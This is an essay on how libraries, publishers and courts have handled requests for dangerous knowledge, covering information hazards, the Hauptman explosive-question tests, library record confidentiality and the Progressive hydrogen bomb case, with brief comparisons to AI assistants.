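# How Libraries, Publishers and Courts Have Handled Requests for Dangerous Knowledge, and What Carries Over to AI Assistants

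## What dangerous knowledge is and where it can be controlled

Dangerous knowledge is true information that can help people cause serious harm to themselves or others. Examples include bomb-making instructions, weapon designs, the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and descriptions of suicide methods. Librarians, publishers, journal editors, officials and judges have spent decades deciding who may have such information, whether to ask people why they want it, and who is responsible for the harm when someone misuses it. Companies that build AI assistants (systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write their own answers to users' questions) now face the same decisions.

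In the 1970s, Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, asked reference librarians a version of the question "How powerful must an explosive be to destroy a house?", as Rootes recounts in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (2003). Demolition contractors, crime novelists, insurance investigators and people who have just watched a film might all want to know, and so might someone who plans to blow up a house.

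A reference librarian who is asked for dangerous knowledge can see the person asking and draws on books that other people wrote. A publisher doesn't hear individual requests and decides once, for all readers, whether to print a text containing that knowledge. A judge usually gets involved after an explosion, when a prosecutor or a bereaved family wants to hold someone besides the bomber responsible for the deaths, and the ruling also affects what librarians and publishers are willing to risk later. An AI assistant resembles the librarian because it replies to one person and can adapt its answer to follow-up questions. But its developer, like a publisher, sets a policy for all users, and the assistant writes the answer itself instead of fetching someone else's book.

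### Information hazards and dual use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This category is much wider than dangerous knowledge. It includes film spoilers, and knowing how close the other car is in a game of chicken, where a driver does better not to know. For bombs and viruses, the most important part of his work is his account of how hazardous information is transmitted.

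A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can be enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard can exist even when every fact is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, so pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom also described an evocation hazard, in which the harm comes from how something is presented. A vivid description can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not. This hazard is more relevant to writing about suicide than to writing about explosives.

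Most dangerous knowledge is also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), took the term from arms control, where it describes products with both military and civilian uses. An explosives manual for road builders could also help a bomber. Descriptions of how burglars defeat a lock help owners choose a better lock. Volokh observed that the same features often make such information both useful and harmful, so an editor cannot simply cut the harmful part. The distributor usually cannot tell which readers intend harm. Volokh found only a few kinds of information with almost no lawful use for a general reader, such as computer passwords and other people's social security numbers.

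### Six places to intervene

Society can try to control dangerous knowledge when it is discovered, published, distributed, requested or possessed. It can also try to control the physical materials needed to turn that knowledge into a weapon. The earlier it intervenes, the more knowledge it keeps from legitimate users as well as dangerous ones.

The simplest way to control dangerous knowledge at the discovery stage is not to look for it. Bostrom pointed out that funders can invest less in finding certain things out, without resorting to bans or secrecy. In his military example, the United States might sensibly hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do and the designs would eventually leak. However, someone has to judge how dangerous a result would be before anybody has it, and researchers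 tend to think well of their own fields. Bostrom therefore suggested including outsiders in such decisions.

At publication, an author, an editor or a government makes one choice for all readers, and that choice is very hard to reverse. Control then passes to distributors such as booksellers, libraries, web hosts and search engines. They can decline to carry a text, or they can offer vetted access, giving information only to people whose identity or purpose someone has checked. Online, a distributor's refusal may achieve little. Volokh noted in 2005 that people copy banned texts to new sites to protest the ban. He thought serious suppression would require Congress to make service providers and search engines block the copies, a far more intrusive system than any internet regulation the United States then had.

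The individual request is the first stage at which anyone can look at the person asking. How much that helps depends on the base rate, the share of askers who mean harm. Suppose that one asker in 10,000 does. Suppose too, generously, that a librarian correctly suspects nine in ten of the dangerous askers and wrongly suspects only one in twenty of the others. Out of 10,000 people, the librarian would suspect about 500, and the chance that any one of them meant harm would be below 1 in 500. These numbers are invented, but whenever the base rate is low, most of the people a careful gatekeeper turns away are harmless.

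A state can also penalise the reader. Section 58 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. An amendment in force since April 2019 extended the offence to viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. The prosecution does not have to show that the reader planned an attack, but the reader can offer a reasonable excuse as a defence. The excuses listed in the Act include journalism, academic research and not having known what the document contained. If a court decided that an answer to the house question was information of this kind, the person who wrote the answer down would bear the legal risk, and the novelist and the contractor would each need a reasonable excuse.

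The last place to apply control is the materials. The chapter of the U.S. Code (2013) on explosives defines importers, manufacturers and dealers, along with "permittees", people who have obtained a permit to use explosives for a lawful purpose. This kind of control leaves libraries unrestricted and checks people when they start to act on a plan. It can be very useful when the information is already public. Bostrom noted that the genomes of Ebola and smallpox were in the public domain while machines for synthesizing DNA kept improving, which leaves the machines and the laboratories as the places where a check could still work. But controlling materials fails when they are household goods, or when the harmful thing is itself information, such as a computer virus.

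### Stopping a text, or paying for it afterwards

A prior restraint is an official order that stops publication before it happens. Later liability is the criminal punishment a publisher may face after publication, or the damages it may owe to people whom a reader hurt. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, though they have never ruled it out. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships. A judge who grants a prior restraint has to predict the harm, while a jury deciding liability can look at harm that has occurred but is too late to prevent it.

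The threat of damages deters publishers more than people with few assets. Volokh argued that a publisher who must pay for every misuse, but earns nothing from most of a text's benefits, will drop valuable texts. A student who copies the same text to a website has no assets worth suing for, so the threat will hardly deter them. US courts generally treat civil and criminal liability alike for free speech purposes.

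Who receives the information matters at least as much as when the law steps in. General publication releases the same text to anyone who wants it, with no knowledge of the individual reader. Tailored help answers one person's question in light of that person's circumstances. For example, a demolition book with a chapter on houses is general publication, but an expert who hears a friend describe his former wife's house and tells him how to demolish it has given tailored help. The harm one guilty reader might do with the book can be weighed against its use to thousands of innocent readers, whereas the expert's answer serves only the friend.

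Liability can also depend on the supplier's state of mind. Under an intent standard, suppliers are liable only if they wanted the information used for harm. Under a knowledge standard, it is enough that they knew a particular recipient meant to do harm. Volokh illustrated the difference with a retired burglar whose friend asks how to disable an alarm. The burglar urges the friend to give up crime and refuses a share of the proceeds, but explains the alarm anyway out of friendship. Because he does not want the burglary to happen, he would be liable only under the knowledge standard. Volokh thought he should be liable, because his advice helps the burglary just as much whether or not he wants it to happen.

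An intent standard can also cover publishers that a knowledge standard misses, so neither is stricter in every case. A publisher might never learn who reads a manual but still hope that readers will use it to kill. An intent standard covers that publisher if a prosecutor can prove the hope, while a knowledge standard tied to a particular recipient does not.

The words "particular recipient" narrow the rule considerably. Every publisher of chemistry textbooks knows that some reader may misuse one. Volokh warned that if this general awareness were enough for liability, the rule would also cover academic articles on computer security flaws and newspaper stories that name websites carrying pirated films. The same limit has long protected sellers of ordinary goods. Courts have generally held a seller of metal-cutting equipment liable only if the seller knew that the particular customer meant to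 break into a building such as a bank.

### The availability argument and uplift

People who supply dangerous knowledge often defend themselves with the availability argument, which holds that supplying information does little harm because it can be found elsewhere. The information often can be found elsewhere. For bomb-making, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions. If a would-be bomber can get the same page from a library, a bookshop and a website, closing off one of these sources only slightly inconveniences the bomber, while also depriving everyone else who uses it.

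Uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with a source's help than with what was already available. The availability argument is in effect that this uplift is close to zero. Whether it is depends on both the source and the asker. A trained chemist may gain nothing from a text that would get a novice past the hardest step.

Volokh accepted that no ban would suppress information completely, but he still gave reasons to expect that an open, reputable source would help criminals somewhat. Criminals want reliable instructions suited to the task, and bombers in particular want instructions that will not kill them. Text from a stranger may contain errors that a cautious reader cannot easily find. He thought organized groups would get good instructions whatever the law did, but loners and beginners might give up or settle for something less dangerous. He also distinguished general knowledge,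 which remains available under almost any ban, from details that only a few people know, such as the password to one computer or the layout of one government building. The argument that information is already available elsewhere does not apply to such details.

Bostrom's attention hazard is a further objection, since repeating a public fact can bring it to the attention of people who had never thought to look for it. But he also saw that clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

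### The American law of advocacy, and the gap where instructions should be

Most of the court cases and much of the legislation on dangerous knowledge come from the United States, so the record depends heavily on the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech and a free press. Other countries set different limits, as the British offence of possession shows, and an American ruling doesn't indicate how a court in London would decide.

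Nearly every American dispute over dangerous knowledge begins from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. Film of the rally showed hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross, and a speech in which the leader said that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The leader's vague threat of future revenge met neither condition.

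*Brandenburg* was about persuasion, and nobody at the rally learned how to do anything. Its test suits persuasion because a speech urging violence is often close to political argument, and other speakers have time to answer it. Instructions are different because, as Volokh pointed out, no counterargument can make a person forget how to build a bomb. The requirement of imminence also fits instructions badly. In an example from the Justice Department's 1997 analysis, excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism* (2013), someone who teaches a client in October to cheat on a tax return due in April has helped with a crime that is six months away. The *Brandenburg* opinion itself hints at the distinction when it quotes an earlier ruling that abstract teaching about the rightness of violence is not the same as "preparing a group for violent action".

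The Supreme Court did not take the matter further for decades. In 2002 Justice John Paul Stevens remarked that the Court had not yet considered whether the First Amendment protects instructional speech, and in 2005 Volokh still found no Supreme Court decision that addressed the question directly. Lower courts had disagreed. Several federal appeals decisions held that speech intended to help with tax evasion, drugmaking or contract killing had no protection, while two others applied the *Brandenburg* test to advice on tax evasion and on running a gang, and protected it. Both of those decisions came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had denied protection in some of the other cases.

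Volokh proposed that the law protect sharing information that helps criminals, except when the speaker tells a few people he knows are likely to use it for crime, when the information has virtually no lawful use, or when it could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. He was confident only of the first exception. Under it, a book may explain what it takes to destroy a house, but a demolition expert may not explain this to a friend who has said whose house he wants to destroy.

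## Librarians asked for dangerous information

People who want information in order to do harm rarely tell the librarian. Institutions that owned dangerous books used to deal with this by keeping them from everyone and making readers apply for exceptions. The Roman Catholic Church published an Index of forbidden books from 1559 until 1966, and a scholar who needed one could ask for a licence to read it. The British Museum's library kept erotica in a locked collection called the Private Case and left those books out of its general catalogue until the 1960s, so readers had to know a title existed before they could apply to see it. These were early forms of vetted access, though they mostly restricted heretical and sexual material.

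American librarians took a different course in 1939, when the American Library Association (ALA), their main professional body, adopted a Library Bill of Rights and a Code of Ethics. Neither has the force of law. The Bill of Rights asked libraries to choose books for their value to readers, whatever the author's politics or religion, and to represent all sides of disputed questions. One of the code's 28 principles obliged librarians "to treat as confidential any private information" they learned through contact with readers, as Kawasaki and Lee recount in *Historical Development of Confidentiality of Library Records in the United States*.

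Librarians failed to uphold that obligation the first time it was seriously tested. In 1942 the War Department ordered libraries to take books on munitions and codes off the shelves and to give the FBI the names of people who asked for them. The ALA itself forwarded the order to 187 libraries. Most librarians who questioned it had practical objections rather than ethical ones, and some who had not received the order complained that the government had left them out.

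The ALA has since revised the code several times. Its preamble, quoted in Touré's *Ethics Assignment* (2022), a library student's coursework, gives librarians a "special obligation to ensure the free flow of information and ideas". The code requires accurate, unbiased and courteous responses to all requests, with no exception for dangerous ones. Its third article, quoted in the ALA's *Policy on Confidentiality of Library Records*, protects the confidentiality of information "sought or received" as well as books borrowed, so it covers a question at the desk even if the reader leaves with nothing. The ALA's *Privacy*, a guide to applying the Library Bill of Rights, adds that people should be able to look for information "without fear of judgment".

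### Thirteen libraries and a suspicious stranger

Robert Hauptman took his question to six public and seven academic libraries. By Rootes's account, he tried to come across as a man of questionable character. After making sure that he was speaking to the reference librarian, he asked for material on building a small explosive, including the chemistry of a particular substance, and then asked whether it could blow up a suburban house.

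None of the librarians refused Hauptman on ethical grounds, according to Crowe and Anthes in *The Academic Librarian and Information Technology*. He was testing whether they were willing to help, not whether their help would make a bombing easier. Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, a column he wrote as president of North Carolina's library association, described the help as "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)".

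Robert Dowd repeated the exercise in 1989 by asking how to freebase cocaine. He too tried 13 academic and public libraries, and again the librarians did not refuse, according to Touré, who relies on a 2014 paper by Barnett.

Hauptman's sample was only thirteen, so even if one in five American reference librarians would have refused, he would have had about a 5 percent chance of meeting none of them. The two tests together make it likely that refusal was uncommon, but they can't show that it never happened. Hauptman was also the only judge of how menacing he looked. Crowe and Anthes thought the librarians had probably not recognised an ethical test and had done what they did for every reader. They also criticised Hauptman for not telling the librarians that they were research subjects, though the test probably couldn't have worked if he had.

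Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues (2001), in *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, ran a similar test in Slovenian public libraries, asking about suicide, necrophilia and photographs of corpses to see whether librarians would be reluctant to help. They concluded that the results reflected the quality of the reference service rather than ethical difficulties. In any experiment of this kind, when a librarian finds nothing, the tester may mistake poor searching for an objection of conscience.

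### The argument over neutrality

Hauptman thought the result was a disgrace. He wrote that supplying such information "implies an abrogation of professional, social, and human responsibility". He believed the librarians had acted on their duty to provide information as if they owed nothing to whoever lived in the house. Dowd got the same result but drew the opposite conclusion, affirming the need for the "unfettered dissemination of information". Counting refusals could not settle their disagreement, which was about how librarians should behave.

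Lawson Crowe, a philosopher, and Susan Anthes, a science librarian, sided with Hauptman in 1988. They believed strongly in free access and wanted librarians to resist censorship based on taste or prejudice. But they argued that everyone has a duty not to assist a crime, and that joining a profession does not cancel it. They pointed to doctors, who must keep patients' secrets but also report gunshot wounds, child abuse and certain contagious diseases. They hoped that a librarian facing Hauptman would put society first, though they did not think the 13 who helped him had acted unethically.

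The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. A doctor who reports a gunshot wound has seen the wound, and a statute specifies in advance that such wounds must be reported. A librarian has only a question and an impression of the person asking it. Crowe and Anthes framed the dilemma around cases where there is "strong reason to believe" that the reader's purposes are illegal, and a shifty manner probably does not meet that standard.

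Holt pointed out that the librarians could not have known whether Hauptman was a bomber or a thriller writer. He recalled an early reply to the article, which noted that Hauptman was a library scholar doing research. Hauptman was harmless, and every librarian who gave him the benefit of the doubt was right to do so. Holt compared this with the case of Amy Simpson, who was seen at a shared computer in her apartment complex in Raleigh, North Carolina, reading a newspaper investigation of demolitions training at a military base, headlined "Bomb School". Some days later the police visited her, thinking she might be a bomber. Holt did leave room for conscience, writing that anyone with concrete knowledge of an unlawful plot has to decide what to do about it, but he objected to treating a question as if it were that knowledge.

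*Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, by Bunge, quotes Dorothy Broderick, another defender of open access, who complained that librarians who protect readers from information reason like censors, who are sure that anything open to misuse will be misused. She was convinced that most people with access to all points of view choose whatever is least destructive, and she worried far more about decisions made in ignorance. This is a good argument for stocking books on drugs, sex or revolution, but a weaker one for giving out information about explosives. Hauptman's critics and supporters could agree that most people would do no harm with the answer and still disagree about how much weight to give the one who would. Broderick was also writing about points of view rather than technical facts such as the properties of an explosive.

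John Swan's defence of neutrality has a similar limit. Swan, a college librarian, argued in *The Freedom to Lie* (1989), a published debate with Noel Peattie, that libraries must give access to what people have said and written even when it is false. Holocaust denial was the hard case. Readers can check a false book against a true one, but another book can't make instructions that work less dangerous, for the reason Volokh gave about counterargument.

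Supporters of social responsibility, on the other side, had trouble saying exactly what a responsible librarian should do. Rosemary Du Mont, in an essay in Hauptman's collection *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (1991), found that they had been "very moralistic" without producing a generally accepted principle on which to base social responsibility. Librarians who wanted to act responsibly had only their own judgment and some vague generalizations about social values. Mark Lenker later turned to Aristotle's virtue ethics in a 2008 article on dangerous questions at the reference desk, according to the student blog post *Aristotle Works Reference* (2013). In this approach, people ask what kind of person an action would make them rather than which rule applies to it. This does not really fill the gap, because two librarians of excellent character could still give the man with the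 suburban house different answers.

Hauptman seems to have ended up taking a middle position. In a later book on library ethics, he listed the marks of good reference service, which include treating all patrons equally and objectively, keeping personal commitments out of the work, and taking care not to "sacrifice everything for the sake of information provision".

### Finding information and advising on its use

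Charles Bunge, a professor of library studies in Wisconsin, offered the most practical rule in this debate, although he did not design it for requests about bombs. He reasoned that a librarian knows more than the reader about where to look, but has no expertise in the reader's values or goals, or in how the reader should use the information. The librarian should therefore decide how to search and let the reader decide what to do with the results. Bunge concluded that the librarian's job is to help people find and use sources, not to interpret what the sources mean or advise on a course of action.

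Bunge had law and medicine in mind. A librarian can find the statute on evictions but should not tell a tenant whether to fight an eviction. Bunge admitted that the line is often hard to draw, since explaining how to use a reference tool easily turns into explaining what an entry in it means.

Hauptman's request involves both finding a source and applying it. A librarian who hands over a chemistry handbook has found a source, but one who works out whether the explosive would bring down a suburban house has applied the source to a target, which is much closer to tailored help. Under Bunge's rule, the visitor would get the handbook and have to do the rest alone.

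However, the rule protects the people in the house only by accident. Bunge's reason for it was that librarians should not give advice they are not qualified to give, so he allowed exceptions for those whose special training qualifies them. His reasoning would therefore allow a former mining engineer at the reference desk to answer the second half of Hauptman's question, even though that librarian could help a bomber most.

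Librarians also take more interest in readers' motives than the neutrality debate suggests. They are trained to conduct a "reference interview", a short conversation to find out what a reader needs, and some of the standard questions are about what the information is for. A critic writing in Public Square Magazine calls the result "moral disengagement", because librarians ask about the purpose without judging it. Knowing the purpose helps them choose the right books, since a demolition contractor and a crime novelist need different ones. But the interview is nearly useless as a security check, because a bomber can claim to be a novelist and the librarian has no way to verify it.

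Touré's assignment was to respond to a hypothetical request from teenagers for car bomb instructions. She would not ask why they wanted them, because she thought that would invade their privacy, and she saw no reason to involve the police. She would help as far as possible and add material on the dangers of making and handling explosives. That is a humane answer if the teenagers are just curious, but it looks less safe if one of them is serious about building a bomb. The added material could help that teenager, since, as Volokh observed, bombers particularly want instructions that will not kill them.

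When librarians face an ethical problem, they seem to consult each other more than the ALA's code. Luo surveyed 212 American reference librarians for *Ethical Issues in Reference*. Almost 64 percent said they were moderately or very familiar with the code, but only about a quarter reported applying it to an ethical problem. Most asked a supervisor or colleague, and some mentioned conscience or gut feeling. About 38 percent said their library had its own ethics policy, and 35 percent did not know whether it had one.

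Luo recruited librarians through three professional email lists, and 80 percent of respondents worked in academic libraries, so the figures may not apply to public libraries. Their most common problems concerned copyright and privacy, such as requests to copy a whole textbook or find personal details about someone else. Explosives and drugs dominate the theoretical literature, but a librarian could easily work at the desk for a whole career without being asked Hauptman's question.

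### Lists of people who read about explosives

In the spring of 1970, during a wave of political bombings in the United States, Internal Revenue Service agents asked to see the Milwaukee Public Library's lending records for books on explosives and guerrilla warfare. The service is part of the Treasury, which was then responsible for registering explosives. The library refused at first, but gave in after the agents obtained an opinion from the city attorney that lending records were public records.

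Agents also visited libraries in Atlanta and Cleveland. The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) reported that agents in several cities wanted the cards for books by Che Guevara too, and that many threatened to subpoena the files when librarians would not give names.

The profession was slow to object. *The unsinkable Miss Philpott*, a scathing account of librarians' conduct, credits Reese Cleghorn, a magazine editor, with exposing the visits. A librarian had tipped him off, but at least two months after the visits began, many others, including the ALA, were still reacting passively.

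The ALA's executive board issued an advisory statement on July 21, 1970. *ALA Executive Board Warns Against Access to Circulation Lists*, in College & Research Libraries News, printed it in full. The board accused the government of trying to turn lending records into "suspect lists". It advised every library to adopt a formal policy that these records were confidential, and to give them to no government agency without a subpoena or similar legal order. It also advised libraries to resist any such order until someone had shown good cause in court. The ALA's council made confidentiality official policy in January 1971, and in 1975 extended it from lending records to any record that identifies a library user.

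The day before the board spoke, Treasury Secretary David Kennedy issued a directive ending general searches of library records, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *ATF Agents No Longer Allowed to Snoop on Libraries*. Kennedy told Congress that there had been no "systematic" checking, only three or four isolated investigations of individuals who might have borrowed books on bomb-making, according to Literary Hub's *The Spy Who Shushed Me*. But librarians told reporters at the time that agents had asked who had borrowed books catalogued under the heading "explosives", which is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's account.

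A list like that is a very poor way to find a bomber. Even the observant librarian imagined in the previous section, who had met the readers, ended up suspecting mostly harmless people. The Treasury's agents would have had only titles and names, and the list would have missed a bomber who stole the book or read it in the library.

Milwaukee's library had complied because a lawyer said that lending records were public, and librarians then worked to make them confidential. In Texas in 1975, a newspaper editor asked to see the records of a county library's fine arts collection, and the librarian refused. The state's attorney general ruled that such records were confidential under constitutional law (American Library Association, 1975). State legislatures then began to pass confidentiality laws. Kawasaki and Lee date the first to Virginia in 1979 and count 48 states and the District of Columbia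 that now have one. The laws differ, but many require a court order before a library can show its records to the police.

### A threat in the margins

Marie Bruce, who directed a public library in Oneonta, New York, had to apply one of these laws to a threat against the president. On November 9, 1983, a staff member checking a returned book of memorial speeches about John F. Kennedy found handwriting in the margins. The writer praised Kennedy's assassin and promised to kill Ronald Reagan on February 18, 1984. Bruce reported the threat to the FBI the next day. When a Secret Service agent asked who had borrowed the book, she told him that New York law required a subpoena.

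According to Kawasaki and Lee, an agent called the statute "some silly state law". An agent who came to the library threw his copy of it on the floor, questioned Bruce's patriotism and tried to make her sign a statement accepting responsibility if anyone attacked the president. Bruce refused to sign, and her library's board supported her. On November 18, under subpoena, she gave the name to a federal grand jury. Six hours later the Secret Service arrested Thomas Currie, the only person who had borrowed the book, and he admitted writing the notes. Families now bring a claim against AI companies comparable to the responsibility the agent tried to place on Bruce, arguing in court that a company should have warned someone about a user.

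Bruce reported the threat at once but identified the reader only under a legal order, eight days later. It helped that the date in the margin was three months away. If the writer had threatened to kill Reagan that weekend, the same delay could have been disastrous, and the subpoena rule has no provision for acting faster in an emergency. Bunge's more flexible guideline would let a librarian break a confidence without an order, but only after very careful thought and when highly certain that silence would have serious consequences.

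Sylvia Seegrist was a regular visitor to the public library in Swarthmore, Pennsylvania. She was often agitated, and the library's director, Janis Lee, had told her staff not to antagonise her. On October 30, 1985, Seegrist checked out some books at about two in the afternoon, after an unpleasant exchange with Lee. An hour and a half later she opened fire at a shopping mall, killing three people and injuring at least seven. Lee had no threat to report, and had thought of Seegrist as a "problem patron" but not as a dangerous one. Hauptman wanted librarians to act on a suspicious manner, but Lee could not have told that Seegrist was dangerous, even though she knew her and had spoken to her that day.

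Lee withheld Seegrist's records until a court ordered their release the following February, and a reporter accused her of protecting a killer. The district attorney took the records as evidence of a carefully planned shooting, while the defence took them as evidence of severe mental illness. If a reading history is this ambiguous when everyone already knows what the reader did, an investigator can learn very little from one beforehand.

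Judges have disagreed about how strong a reason investigators need to see borrowing records. In Iowa, investigators looking into cattle mutilations, with no clear suspect, asked the Des Moines library who had borrowed any of 16 books on witchcraft and the occult. The state's Supreme Court allowed the request in 1983, holding that the state's interest in a criminal investigation outweighed the readers' privacy. In Texas, a district attorney investigating the abandonment of a child subpoenaed the names of everyone who had borrowed a book on childbirth in the previous nine months. No evidence suggested that the person who left the child had used the library, and in 1990 a judge threw out the subpoena as a fishing expedition.

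### The FBI and the Patriot Act

The laws restrained police officers who asked for records, but agents could still ask library employees informally for help, as they did in the FBI's Library Awareness Program. The bureau suspected that Soviet agents were collecting technical data from American scientific libraries. PEN America's *Law enforcement & reader privacy* reports that FBI agents asked library staff to report people from "hostile foreign nations" who used unclassified scientific material. The agents paid attention to foreign names and accents. They often had no subpoena and tried to intimidate junior employees.

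The program became public in 1987, after a reference librarian at Columbia University overheard two agents questioning a clerk. In 1988 the ALA demanded an end to the program. The following year it obtained FBI documents covering checks on 266 people, whom Kawasaki and Lee describe as opponents of the program.

Librarians could be jailed for refusing to help the government. Zoia Horn served 20 days for refusing to testify about an alleged plot, according to SPYSCAPE's *Surveillance in the Stacks*. The FBI had learned of the alleged plot from a prison inmate who worked in her library.

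After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad antiterrorism law. Section 215 allowed the FBI to demand records from libraries and bookshops with the approval of a special court that meets in secret, and it barred librarians from telling the reader. John Ashcroft, then attorney general, accused librarians and other critics of "baseless hysteria" about the section. Librarians had some grounds for concern about government demands in general, since a 2005 sampling of ALA members found at least 200 law enforcement requests for information since the attacks. That total would include routine requests from local police as well as those from the FBI. Congress let Section 215 lapse in 2020.

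Some of the federal demands were very broad. According to an account published by the American Booksellers Association, the FBI subpoenaed a library for the names of everyone who had borrowed a particular book since November 2001, because someone had written a hostile religious statement in its margin. The library's lawyer had already found through a Google search that the statement nearly matched words from a 1998 interview with Osama bin Laden. The margin note in the Oneonta case, by contrast, was a threat with a date.

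The best-known challenge came from Connecticut and concerned a national security letter rather than Section 215. The FBI can use these letters to demand records without going to court, and the Patriot Act had made them much easier to send. In 2005 two agents delivered one to George Christian, who ran the Library Connection, a computer network shared by 27 Connecticut libraries. They wanted information on whoever had used its computers during one 45-minute period that February. The letter barred Christian for life from telling anyone about it, with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

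Christian told the agents that he thought this was unconstitutional. He and three colleagues on the network's executive committee sued the attorney general under the name John Doe. Democracy Now!'s *Librarians Unbound* tells the story firmly from their side. The four watched the first hearing on closed-circuit television in a locked room in another city, because the government considered their presence in court a threat to national security. One of them, Peter Chase, had publicly debated the local federal prosecutor about the Patriot Act, but now had to stay silent while that prosecutor toured Connecticut reassuring people that the act was not being used against libraries.

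Judge Janet Hall ruled in September 2005 that the gag violated the librarians' right to free speech, but it stayed in place while the government appealed. Congress renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006 without hearing from the librarians. Six weeks later the government stopped defending the gag, which ended their challenge before a higher court could rule. The librarians could now talk about their letter, but they had not won a ruling that would protect other libraries.

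Meanwhile, the ALA had encouraged libraries to use software that erases the record of a loan once the reader has returned the book and paid any fines. This defence did not depend on judges, because a library cannot give an agent a name it has not kept, even under a valid subpoena. With such software, Marie Bruce would have had nothing to tell the grand jury in Oneonta. AI companies, by contrast, store conversations and scan them for signs of harm.

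## The hydrogen bomb article: United States v. The Progressive

In March 1979 the United States government asked a federal judge to stop The Progressive from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of around 40,000. Librarians deal with readers one at a time, but this order would keep the article from everyone. The judge granted the order, and as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

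### How Howard Morland wrote the article

Howard Morland was a freelance journalist who opposed nuclear weapons and thought secrecy led citizens to leave nuclear policy to experts. He had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He set out to find the one central technical fact about the hydrogen bomb that was still secret. According to Wellerstein's history of the hydrogen bomb secret, *From classified to commonplace*, he got the idea from a 1976 book by Herbert York, a former head of a nuclear weapons laboratory. York attacked the secrecy around the bomb but declined to reveal that fact.

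Morland read public sources, including children's encyclopedias, interviewed former laboratory employees and tried out his ideas on physicists who had no access to secrets. He also toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, usually telling people who he was and what he was writing. When a congressman sent the department questions about plutonium production on his behalf, the department classified the questions. Morland never had a security clearance, but someone may have let a classified idea slip in conversation with him. That possibility slightly weakens the claim that anyone with a library card could have written the article.

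The managing editor, Samuel Day, sent drafts to reviewers, and one reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years Rathjens had challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. Day then sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. The editors refused. On March 7 their lawyer said they would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order, and the government sued the next day.

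### Secret from the moment it exists

Most American government secrets are secret because an official classified them. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate system, whose origins the historian Wellerstein (2022) traces in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers "all data" on making or using atomic weapons. Officials can remove information from this category but cannot add to it, which Congress intended as a limit on their power.

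Nuclear weapons information is therefore "born secret". A physicist who works out a bomb design without ever seeing a government document has created restricted data. The Act makes it a crime to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" such data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. This is looser than a standard that requires knowledge about a particular recipient, because a publisher can be liable if it only has reason to believe that some foreign government would benefit.

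James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times executive, quoted the government's briefs in *'Born Classified'* (1979), a column published three days before the main hearing. The government argued that parts of Morland's article were secret even if they were his "original work product".

Before 1979, officials had mostly relied on asking publishers to withhold information. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for Scientific American in 1950, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine to hold his article back. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Wellerstein notes that the commission and its successors generally avoided testing whether a court would enforce the born-secret rule against a private citizen.

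### Judge Warren's reasoning

The only federal judge in Madison was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. When he temporarily banned publication on March 9, Warren said he would have to think "long and hard" before he gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. On March 26 he extended the ban until a full trial.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that any prior restraint is strongly presumed unconstitutional. He then turned to the exception for wartime troop movements that the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota*. He reasoned that because a nuclear war could start without warning or preparation, publishing technical details of the hydrogen bomb was comparable to publishing troop positions in wartime.

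The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Warren thought that case was different because the history described events at least three years old and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing restricted data. Goodale had already disputed this last point. The espionage law the government cited in 1971 also punished anyone who "communicates" defence information, but a judge had held that Congress deliberately left publishing out of it. Warren was still convinced that the similar words in the Atomic Energy Act covered publication in a magazine.

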